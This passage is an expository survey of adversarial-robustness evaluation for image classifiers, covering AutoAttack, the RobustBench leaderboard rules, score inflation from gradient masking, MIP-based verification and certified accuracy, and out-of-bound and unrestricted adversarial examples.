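Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the margin loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes the margin loss to −2,000 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5.

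To target one wrong class t, the attack replaces the maximum in the numerator with z_t. When t has the third-highest logit, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the loss stays at −1 whatever the attack does. Croce and Hein therefore replace z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits.

AutoAttack has settings, such as the three-quarters threshold and the 5,000 queries, but Croce and Hein fixed them for all models, so people who run the standard version can't weaken it by mistake or fit it to a particular defence. Croce and Hein proposed it as a "minimal test" for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. Its results vary little with the random seed. Croce and colleagues ran it with four seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation was below 0.02 points for each model.

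### Which models may enter

A fixed attack is useful only if models can't defeat it with a trick. RobustBench therefore imposes three restrictions, which Croce and colleagues justify as follows.

- **The model must in general have non-zero gradients.** This excludes thermometer encoding and other defences that round the input. Attacks that need no gradients are usually weaker, and BPDA is hard to standardise.
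- **The model must give the same answer every time.** Averaging over random draws does not always make an attack strong enough. Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define, since the model may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. This restriction excludes ME-Net.
- **The model must not run an optimisation loop while classifying.** Some defences search for a cleaner version of each image before they classify it. Computing a gradient through every step of that search is very difficult or very expensive.

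These restrictions select for models that are easy to test and may exclude a robust defence. Croce and colleagues admit that this could discourage some kinds of research and say they will relax a restriction once a reliable standard test exists for the models it excludes.

Authors must also publish a paper and share the model's weights, at least with the maintainers. The maintainers can list a score that authors measured themselves, but they label it as unverified and may remove it if they never receive the weights.

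To catch gradient masking in models that meet all three restrictions, AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The k-winners-take-all model by Xiao and co-authors prompted this rule. Square Attack lowered the model's accuracy by more than ten points, to 18.50%, and 30 restarts lowered it to 7.40%.

RobustBench shows the result of this check beside each model. In April 2026, the entry was "unknown" for 31 of the 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board, including the network of Mądry and colleagues.

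### The best-known column

RobustBench ranks models by their best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy measured under AutoAttack or any other attack that the maintainers have accepted. The leaderboard lists this figure beside the AutoAttack score. Anyone who finds a stronger attack can submit the result through the project's GitHub page.

In April 2026, the best-known figure was lower than AutoAttack's for 16 of the 98 models. For eleven of these, the defence's own developers had added MultiTargeted to AutoAttack, which lowered accuracy by between 0.01 and 0.13 percentage points. For a twelfth, MixedNUTS, the developers had adapted AutoAttack to their defence, which lowered accuracy from 70.08% to 69.71%. Accuracy for the other four fell by between 2 and 11 points.

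For the remaining 82 models, the two columns are identical. Attackers may have tried and failed to beat AutoAttack on these models, or nobody may have tried.

The column also leaves out some stronger attack results. It lists 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, but the best attack on that network's own leaderboard leaves 44.00%. For the TRADES model, it lists 53.08%, compared with 52.92% on the model's own leaderboard. These gaps are small, which suggests that AutoAttack is close to the best anyone can do on ordinary adversarially trained models. After years of public attacks on two of the best-known ones, the best attacks fool them on only 4 and 16 more images out of 10,000 than AutoAttack does.

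### Where the CIFAR-10 board stands

The top entry in April 2026 was a 2024 model by Bartoldson and co-authors, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The network by Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, with 44.04%. The table shows the best entry from each year in which the highest score rose. In the network names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width multiplier.

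| Year | Network | Added training data | Best-known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | extra images | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra images | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra images | 66.56% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 73.71% |

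The board appears to have stopped growing. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* counted 98 robust models on it, published from 2018 to 2024. The count was the same in April. The other boards seem to have slowed too, since the newest dated model in the project's ImageNet table is from September 2024.

In May 2026, the project page still described the leaderboard as actively maintained and invited new models and attacks. Its latest news item was from May 2022, but the maintainers added many models after that date. Hosting cost them almost nothing when they drew up their maintenance plan, but testing one WideResNet-28-10 took about 12 hours on a graphics processor. The maintainers rely on their own research groups' machines for testing.

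A better model may exist that nobody has submitted, so the lack of newer entries does not show that robustness stopped improving in 2024. Researchers still treat the board as current. *Auto-ART* (2026) used the board's top ten models from March 2026 as test models, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) called RobustBench the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness.

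### Records that did not last

The model in second place once had a higher score than the one in first. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported 75.28% under AutoAttack, 1.57 points above the model by Bartoldson and co-authors. It used that same model with its weights unchanged and added a new operation before each activation function, the simple non-linear step that follows a layer.

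The operation works on the features that the network computes from an image. For each channel, a set of features that share a filter, it uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images. A feature with value a becomes

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and a otherwise

For example, if μ is 2, σ is 1 and α is 0.25, all values from 1.75 to 2.25 become 2, while 2.4 stays the same. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image but that an attacker can exploit them.

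Inside that band, however, the output doesn't change with the input, so the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledged this gradient masking and ran two more checks on a much smaller network, a ResNet-18. Under Square Attack, MeanSparse with α = 0.2 raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also designed an adaptive attack that penalises changes to features inside the band, so that it concentrates on changes that affect the output. Accuracy under this attack was 53.56%, which is 0.33 points lower than under ordinary PGD but still above the 51.56% without MeanSparse.

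Neither check replaced the missing gradient. The attack now listed on RobustBench combines APGD with BPDA, which substitutes a usable gradient for that of the blocked features. It left the large model with 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the original. MeanSparse suffered the same reversal on the other boards, and so had a defence from 2021 that used a neural ODE:

| Defence | Board | Original model | With defence, AutoAttack | With defence, best known |
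|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| MeanSparse | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |
| Neural ODE | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, the defence seemed to improve the original model under AutoAttack but scored below it under the stronger attack. These figures are all upper bounds, so they don't prove that MeanSparse made the models less robust, but they remove the main evidence that it made them more robust.

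RobustBench shows no warning for either MeanSparse entry on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board. The results for the small network suggest why. With MeanSparse at α = 0.2, its accuracy was 50.37% under APGD, which uses gradients, and 60.30% under Square Attack, which does not. The masking weakened APGD, but not enough to make Square Attack the stronger attack. The warning therefore detects severe masking but can miss a distortion of two or three points, which is enough to change the order of the top entries.

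The small gain under Square Attack was also weak evidence for MeanSparse. Square Attack left accuracy ten points higher than APGD did, so it missed many adversarial examples, and a defence can do better against such an attack without becoming more robust.

A neural ODE is a network component that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The 2021 defence attached one to an existing robust model and reached 71.28% under AutoAttack, and in this case the board does show a warning. Adding a simple transfer attack, built with APGD on the original model, lowered the figure to 64.20%. No other model from before 2024 has a best-known figure above 71.07%, so the neural ODE defence would have held the record for more than two years if its score had stayed at 71.28%.

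Anyone who adds a component to a robust model can easily run the same test. If adversarial examples for the original model also fool the new one, the component has not removed those weaknesses. The test would not be enough in every case, since the MeanSparse revisions required an attack through the new operation itself. Both kinds of revision nevertheless came from ideas published by 2018.

### What a higher rank shows

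A model's developers can raise its score by improving the training method, enlarging the network or adding data, and the rank combines all three.

On the CIFAR-10 board, the top 37 models all used real or synthetic training images beyond the dataset's own. The best model without them ranks 38th, with 58.09% robust accuracy. That is 14 points above the network of Mądry and colleagues, less than half the gain of the top model, which reaches 73.71%. The board's column for extra data shows a cross for the top model, and only a note under the title mentions its 300 million synthetic images.

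Some papers have several entries, so the effects can be roughly separated. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) has three models trained with 100 million synthetic images. The smallest, a PreActResNet-18, scores 58.50%, the WideResNet-28-10 scores 63.38%, and the WideResNet-70-16 scores 66.10%. Using a larger network therefore raised the score by up to 7.6 points.

The effect of data was even larger for *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), which proposed a new training loss. Its WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images scores 67.73%, while its slightly deeper WideResNet-34-10 trained without them scores 57.09%. The synthetic data therefore accounts for most of this ten-point gap. A 2023 model with the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture and number of synthetic images scores 67.31%, so the new loss accounts for at most about 0.4 points of the improvement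 over that model.

A fairer comparison of training methods has to hold the other factors constant. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, did this for more than twenty methods, most of which aim to make adversarial training cheaper. For the two CIFAR datasets, they trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) with each method, used no outside data and repeated the training three times. These are some of the average accuracies under AutoAttack:

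| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 7,027 seconds |
| NU-AT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 2,937 seconds |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 2,605 seconds |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 2,647 seconds |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33% | 21.44% | 6,954 seconds |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 1,996 seconds |

On CIFAR-10, the best four methods are within 0.6 points of each other. Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training, made ten times that much difference to PGD training. It works with many training methods, so a paper that combines it with a new method could easily attribute the effect of the averaging to the new method.

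Rank also depended on the dataset. NU-AT was second on CIFAR-10 and last on CIFAR-100. Another method, ELLE, had a standard deviation of 25 points in its CIFAR-10 score across the three training runs. A RobustBench entry is a single trained network, so it cannot show whether training the same way again would give a similar result.

Pan and Yao did not test the methods at the top of RobustBench, and differences on a ResNet-18 may not carry over to networks many times larger. They had an interest in the outcome, since LIET is their own method. But LIET didn't come first on either CIFAR dataset, and they had no reason to favour plain PGD with weight averaging, which scored high.

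They are also concerned that a generator that produces hundreds of millions of synthetic training images may produce some that closely resemble test images, which would make a model seem more robust than it would be on new photographs. Around 2021, Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually also had higher robust accuracy on similar images from other collections. But at that time, no one had yet submitted a model trained on 300 million synthetic images.

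Someone who just wants a robust CIFAR-10 classifier can use the top model regardless of how it was trained. But to find out whether a new training method works, a researcher needs to compare it with an older one on the same network, with the same data and a similar amount of training compute.

### Adapting to a fixed test

A defence developed against AutoAttack may be hard to break only for AutoAttack, and developing a defence against a single AI agent carries the same risk.

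This can happen in good faith. Amini and colleagues chose α by trying a range of values and looking for high accuracy under the first part of AutoAttack, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. They worried about overfitting to the test images, so they checked the training images and found a similar pattern. Because they used the same attack on both sets, this check could not reveal overfitting to the attack.

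Croce and colleagues expected the problem, and their main response is the column for best-known robust accuracy. They describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and encourage outsiders to attack models on the leaderboard, especially those with a warning. They have promised to replace AutoAttack if another parameter-free attack proves consistently stronger with a similar amount of computation.

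The column has exposed inflated records, but it depends on people attacking the listed models. On the CIFAR-10 board, 12 of the 16 figures lower than AutoAttack's came from the developers' own tests. Croce and colleagues had criticised robust-ml because volunteers tested its defences too rarely, and their own board partly shares this weakness.

No stronger standard attack has clearly emerged either. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends AttackBench for finding reliable attacks, but the two best attacks in AttackBench for ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10 were forms of APGD, which AutoAttack already contains. Pan and Yao also tested their models with CR Attack, which Pan and co-authors had introduced in 2025. On CIFAR-10, average scores under CR Attack were at most 0.07 points lower than under AutoAttack for any training method, and for several methods they were higher. On CIFAR-100, the largest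 reduction was 0.63 points, for PGD training without weight averaging.

CR Attack could also be much weaker than AutoAttack. On the unstable ELLE models, it left 39.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while AutoAttack left 32.46%. These comparisons used small networks, but they agree with the older leaderboards, where specialised attacks beat AutoAttack by only a few images. Newer general attacks have therefore barely lowered the scores of ordinary adversarially trained models. The large reductions came from attacks designed for one specific defence, so a high AutoAttack score is more suspect when the model has an unusual component.

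A new test validated against AutoAttack can also share its blind spots. *Auto-ART* proposes a faster measure of robustness and reports a rank correlation of 0.82 with AutoAttack on ten models from the leaderboard, so the two put about 41 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order. This agreement shows that the measure can replace AutoAttack for quick screening, but not that either would rank a model like MeanSparse correctly.

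Some researchers shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computing time, which raises scores by about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench. The paper applies the same shortened test to the older models it uses for comparison, so its ranking is fair. But comparing its scores directly with those on RobustBench could rank a model too high, because fourth and fifth place there are only 0.38 points apart.

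## Checking attack scores against mathematical proof

An attack score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Verification software can supply a lower bound, by proving for individual images that no allowed change alters the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which someone has such a proof. All of these images also count towards robust accuracy, so

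certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack score

For example, if a verifier proves 70 of 100 images safe and the model still classifies 75 correctly under attack, its robust accuracy is between 70% and 75%, and only five images are undecided.

### Turning a network into inequalities

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used mixed integer programming, a standard method for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method suits networks made of linear steps and ReLUs. A ReLU outputs y = max(x, 0), so it leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

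Linear steps can go into the program as they are. For each ReLU, the verifier first computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the input x, valid for every allowed version of the image. It then adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u · a

y ≤ x − l · (1 − a)

If a is 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. For example, if l is −2, u is 3 and x is 1, then a cannot be 0, because y would have to be both 0 and at least 1. So a must be 1, which makes y equal to 1, the correct output.

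The program also requires that every pixel stay within ε of its original value and that some wrong class get a higher score than the correct one. If the solver finds values that meet all the conditions, the pixel values among them form an adversarial example. If it shows that no such values exist, it has proved the model robust on that image. Given enough time, a complete verifier always reaches one of these two answers. Incomplete verifiers are faster but work with a region larger than the set of outputs the network can produce, so they fail to prove robustness for some images on which the model is robust.

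With n ReLUs that could be on or off, there may be 2ⁿ combinations to rule out. The solver avoids checking most of them by first letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear and quick to solve. If this looser problem has no solution, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the solver picks one ReLU, sets its a to 0 and then to 1, and tries again in each case.

A ReLU needs no such variable if its input is always positive or always negative. Raising ε widens the range of every input, so more ranges include zero. Adding layers has a similar effect, because the fastest way to compute the limits ignores how units' values depend on each other. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the fast method gives it a range from −1 to 1. Tjeng and colleagues therefore used the fast method first, then a slower method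 with tighter limits only where the range still included zero.

Training affects verification time as much as size does. Two of their MNIST networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs. In the one trained to be provably robust, an average of 121 ReLUs per image could be either on or off at ε = 0.1, and verification took 3.5 seconds. In the one trained with PGD, the average was 546, and verification took 136 seconds. Another network trained to be provably robust had ten times as many ReLUs, but verification took only 46 seconds.

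### How much PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues examined five MNIST networks and, for every test image, either found an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation or proved that none exists. One was a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units, adversarially trained with PGD. The other four were convolutional networks, each trained for provable robustness at a different perturbation limit ε.

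| Training | ε | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 71 |
| For provability | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 27 |
| For provability | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 114 |
| For provability | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 309 |
| For provability | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 976 |

At ε = 0.4, 2,285 of the images that the network normally classified correctly had an adversarial example, and PGD missed 43% of them. At ε = 0.1, it missed 11% on the network trained for provability. PGD failed most often when the nearest adversarial example was just inside the bound. Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that someone could therefore make a network look robust under PGD by training it to have as many of its adversarial examples as possible near the bound.

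For the larger PGD-trained network, the verifier could not decide every image within its limit of 20 minutes per image. It proved 92.79% of images safe at ε = 0.1, while the best attack result left 95.79% correctly classified. PGD alone had left 95.90%, so its score could be too high by anywhere from 0.11 to 3.11 percentage points.

An undecided image may be vulnerable to an attack that hasn't been found, or it may be safe but hard to prove safe. On another small MNIST network, the verifier proved 69.19% of images safe, against an upper bound of 85.64%. Tjeng and colleagues then zeroed the smallest 80% of the weights in the network's first layer and the smallest 25% in its second. The proved share rose to 81.74%, while the upper bound fell slightly to 84.97%. The altered network is not quite the same model, but the result suggests that most of the original gap came from images that were safe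 but hard to prove safe.

### The smallest change that works

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, had used a slower complete verifier, Reluplex, to find the smallest change that would make a network assign each of ten MNIST images to each of the nine wrong classes. The verifier determined whether an adversarial example existed within a given distance, and they narrowed the distance until they knew the minimum to within 0.001. This was feasible only because the network had fewer than 100 hidden units.

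On an adversarially trained version of the network, 81 of the 90 searches finished. In these cases, a strong gradient-based attack had found changes averaging 0.211, while the true minimum averaged 0.193. This small difference can matter when ε is fixed. If the smallest successful change is 0.28 and an attack finds only one of 0.31, the model appears robust at ε = 0.3 when it is not.

Carlini and colleagues took this closeness as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that gradient-based attacks are near the best possible. But in many cases the smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack had found. In the most extreme cases, the gradient initially pointed away from the nearest adversarial example, and starting from random points did not help much. The two images on which PGD failed but the interval attack later succeeded may be examples of the same problem.

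The experiment also gave the first proof that adversarial training can make a network more robust to all attacks, including future ones. In the 35 cases where the search finished on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, the smallest change needed to fool the network rose from an average of 0.039 to 0.165. It fell in seven of the 35, so adversarial training made the network easier to fool in those cases. The experiment used only ten images and a tiny network, which is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens in larger models.

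### Repairing PGD

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, tested whether known weaknesses of PGD explained the gap between its results and the proved figures. One weakness is that the gradient vanishes when the loss is close to zero, which they avoided by aiming at the second most likely class. Another is that a ReLU with a negative input passes on no gradient, even if the next step of the attack would switch it on. They used BPDA to replace the ReLU with a smooth function when computing the gradient. They also chose some starting points where the gradient changes quickly.

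They tried the repaired attack on four networks trained to be provable:

| Dataset | ε | PGD | Repaired PGD | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 54.96% | 54.09% | 52.40% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 78.96% | 77.35% | 75.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 51.76% | 51.18% | 49.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 23.49% | 22.86% | 22.40% |

The repairs closed about 30% to 60% of each gap. On the first network, where the proved figure is exact, the repaired attack still missed 169 adversarial examples per 10,000 images. The attack used only 50 gradient computations on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, far fewer than the attacks on the challenge leaderboards. These gaps may therefore overstate what a thorough attack would miss.

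### The price of a proof

One model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a proven lower bound on its accuracy as well as an attack score. For perturbations of up to 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, and the proof guarantees at least 32.24%. At most 40 of the 10,000 test images therefore withstand AutoAttack but aren't proven robust, so no future attack can lower the score by more than 0.40 points.

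The model comes from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which reports 34.29% accuracy under 200-step PGD. PGD alone therefore left 205 images undecided, and AutoAttack fooled the model on at least 165 of them.

The gap is this small because the model was trained for provability. Unlike adversarial training, this lowers a loss that is guaranteed to be at least as high as the true worst-case loss. The usual method, interval bound propagation, passes a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network and assumes the worst combination at the end. These limits are loose on ordinary networks, but training pushes the weights towards values that make them tight. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, a 2018 paper, reports an MNIST network with 97.89% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 and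 97.77% proved accuracy, a difference of 12 images.

The tradeoff is lower ordinary accuracy. The RobustBench model correctly classifies only 44.73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, about half as many as the network of Mądry and colleagues. Its robust accuracy is also low, though it is known almost exactly.

The trade-off is milder on MNIST. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a network with 98.85% ordinary accuracy and 93.98% certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the corresponding figures were 53.69% and 35.84%. The highest certified accuracy in the paper's comparison was 40.39%, for SortNet, whose architecture limits how much its output can change when the input does.

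### Verifiers and the challenge models

RobustBench lists no proved robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 networks from the Mądry and TRADES challenges, and there appears to be no useful lower bound for the two MNIST networks either. The closest evidence comes from Melis and colleagues, who also trained networks with ordinary adversarial training. The one for MNIST at ε = 0.3 kept 93.83% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the one for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 kept 41.99%, so both resemble the challenge models. They ran a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on the first ten images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it proved none of the images safe.

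They list the certified accuracy of these networks as approximately zero. Ten images are a small sample. A verifier that can prove robustness on a quarter of all images would still fail on ten in a row about 6% of the time. On the MNIST network, however, AutoAttack had failed on nearly all images, so most of the ten were probably robust but too hard for the verifier to prove robust.

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It uses a graphics processor to compute linear upper and lower limits on the network's output, and splits ReLUs into on and off cases where those limits are too loose. It still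 uses mixed-integer programming, but only for smaller networks. Second place in 2026 went to a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University had built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The size of the competition's networks can give a misleading idea of what verifiers can do. The largest image classifier had 138 million parameters but only 18 tasks, some of which allowed changes to just one pixel. The two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 had at most 76,000 parameters and about 60% ordinary accuracy, and their ε was 1/255, an eighth of the challenge bound. The proposers had removed images that a simple verifier could prove or that PGD could break, so these tasks were hard for networks of that size. They were still far from the task of verifying a wide, adversarially trained network at 8/255.

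No one has established more than an upper bound on the challenge models' robust accuracy. The true values may be close to the best leaderboard scores, since strong attacks came within a few points of the proven values on most networks that have both. But those networks were small or trained to be provable, so other models may not have similar gaps. The MNIST score calls for particular caution because PGD missed more adversarial examples on MNIST as ε grew.

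Proofs can still settle some comparisons with the challenge models. The 2019 paper that produced the RobustBench model also reports an MNIST network with 92.98% certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. The best attacks reduce Mądry's MNIST network to 88.00% accuracy and the TRADES network to 92.46%, so the 2019 network is more robust than either at this bound, regardless of future attacks. On CIFAR-10, SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% is below the 44.00% that Mądry's network keeps under attack, so it is unknown which of the two is more robust.

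## What robust accuracy leaves out

Attacks and proofs on the challenge models both cover only changes within an ℓ∞ bound. Real attackers don't have to stay within that bound, and a change within it can still turn one digit into another. A model can therefore score well without being robust in the ordinary sense.

### Attacks outside the stated bound

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the MNIST challenge network without the 0.3 limit. They used EAD, an attack that looks for an altered image x near the original x₀ by minimising

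c · f(x) + β · ‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

The term f(x) falls as a wrong class's score rises above the others, until its lead reaches a margin that the attacker sets. Under the squared term alone, tiny changes add almost nothing to the penalty, so the attack spreads them over the whole image. Adding the ℓ1 term, the total change over all pixels, causes the attack to leave most pixels unchanged and change a few by a large amount.

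Sharma and Chen built the altered images on three ordinary networks with the same architecture as the challenge network, then tried them on the challenge network itself. They used 1,000 test images and tuned PGD's ε for comparison. The two right-hand columns give the average change to the images in successful untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Total change (ℓ1) | Largest pixel change (ℓ∞) |
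|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, margin 10 | 27.4% | 39.9% | 19.2 | 0.80 |
| EAD, margin 30 | 85.8% | 94.5% | 34.3 | 0.97 |
| EAD, margin 50 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 57.7 | 1.00 |
| PGD | 68.5% | 99.9% | 270.5 | 0.80 |

The challenge rules let an attacker change each of an image's 784 pixels by up to 0.3, for a total change of up to 235. The EAD attack fooled the network on nearly every image with about a quarter of that total, but it broke the rules by changing some pixels almost from black to white.

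PGD did just as well in the untargeted case once it could exceed the limit, so a high success rate alone is not surprising. The result matters only if the altered images still look like the original digits. Sharma and Chen judged this by eye and found EAD's images much cleaner than PGD's. But the untargeted images they compared came from the version with a margin of 10, which succeeded only 39.9% of the time. The version that almost always succeeded made changes three times as large in total, and nobody outside the team labelled its images.

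Raising ε would not have made the robustness claim cover these attacks. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network at ε = 0.4 and above, training failed and accuracy fell to about 11%. A useful ε also has to stay below 0.5, so no ℓ∞ claim can cover changing a pixel from black to white.

Carlini and colleagues, who include Mądry, replied in their 2019 guidelines that an attack must stay within a defence's stated threat model. They cite Sharma and Chen's work as useful research because it shows that a system may have limited value in practice, but they do not count it as a break. Mądry and colleagues never claimed that their network would resist such changes. The reply is correct, but the practical problem remains, because someone who reads that a network is "robust" may well expect it to withstand a few dozen altered pixels.

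Robustness to one kind of change sometimes carries over to others. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that defences can resist attacks under threat models they were not trained for. In *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), adversarial fine-tuning made ResNet-50 networks more robust to structural changes to images but not to changes in colour. An ℓ∞ score doesn't show which other changes a model will withstand, so each kind needs its own test.

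### A contest without a bound

In 2018, researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI proposed a contest with no limit on how much an image could be changed. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, pointed out that real attackers often don't have to make small changes. Entrants could photograph a bird, render one in 3D, edit several pictures together or produce a new one with a generative model. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) had already proposed using generative models for attacks in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*.

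Without a bound, the organisers could no longer assume that an altered image keeps the label of the original. Somebody has to look at it. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, therefore chose a task on which people hardly ever disagree, telling birds from bicycles, and proposed these rules:

1. A defender publishes a model with its code and weights. For each image, the model answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains.
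2. To qualify, the model must answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs. It may abstain on the rest, and on any image from an attacker.
3. A review board picks promising defences and puts a small prize on each.
4. Attackers submit any images they like, up to ten a day per team.
5. At least three people label each image. It counts only if all of them are certain that it shows one of the two objects and not the other. The object must also be real, complete and unobstructed.
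6. One confident wrong answer breaks the defence. The first defence to last 90 days wins half the prize pool.

This standard is much harsher than robust accuracy, under which a model that fails on a quarter of the images can lead the board. Allowing models to abstain makes it more achievable, since a model that recognises anything unusual and declines to answer would win. Defenders could also appeal if they thought an image was ambiguous.

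Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. One rotated and shifted the images, and SPSA made ℓ∞ changes by estimating gradients from the model's outputs. The boundary attack looked for small ℓ2 changes using only the model's decisions. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project page, lists these scores, with each model abstaining on 20% of the images:

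| Bird-or-bicycle model | Date | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | Sep 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | Jan 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | Dec 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The warm-up also had a version with two classes of MNIST digits. A small network listed there as a baseline for Mądry and colleagues' PGD training got 0% under rotations and shifts. It kept only 19.6% under SPSA, so it was weak even against bounded changes, and its result doesn't show how well the method works in general.

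A perfect score in the warm-up meant little by itself, as Brown and colleagues had warned. They described a worthless defence that adds random noise to the image and rounds the model's output to 0 or 1. The noise stops the boundary attack, and the rounding leaves SPSA with no gradient to estimate.

In April 2020, the organisers wrote that they were checking the LLR_ADV_TRAIN entry, by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, and preparing to launch the full contest. The full contest appears never to have opened, so no defence seems to have faced the test it was meant to provide. The last change to the contest's code dates from 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*.

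### Changes within the bound that alter the right answer

A bound can also be loose enough to allow changes that alter the correct label, but the usual scoring still uses the original label. If an attacker can turn a 3 into a 5 without exceeding ε, a model that still answers "3" is wrong but counts as robust.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied this kind of failure, in which the right answer changes but the model's answer does not. They describe a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Small changes seldom affect it, so it is very robust under the ℓ∞ bound. But faint grey strokes that turn a 1 into a 4 to a human can vanish when the classifier rounds them to black.

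To find such images automatically, they took a test digit and searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then moved the test digit's pixels towards that match as far as the bound allowed. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. When the ℓ∞ attack had changed which digit people saw, robust models gave the new label less than 5% of the time.

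Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the work and also made some of the images by hand. They counted an attack as successful if at least about 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original:

| Bound on MNIST | Automated attack | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
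| ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The labellers never changed their answer on unaltered digits.

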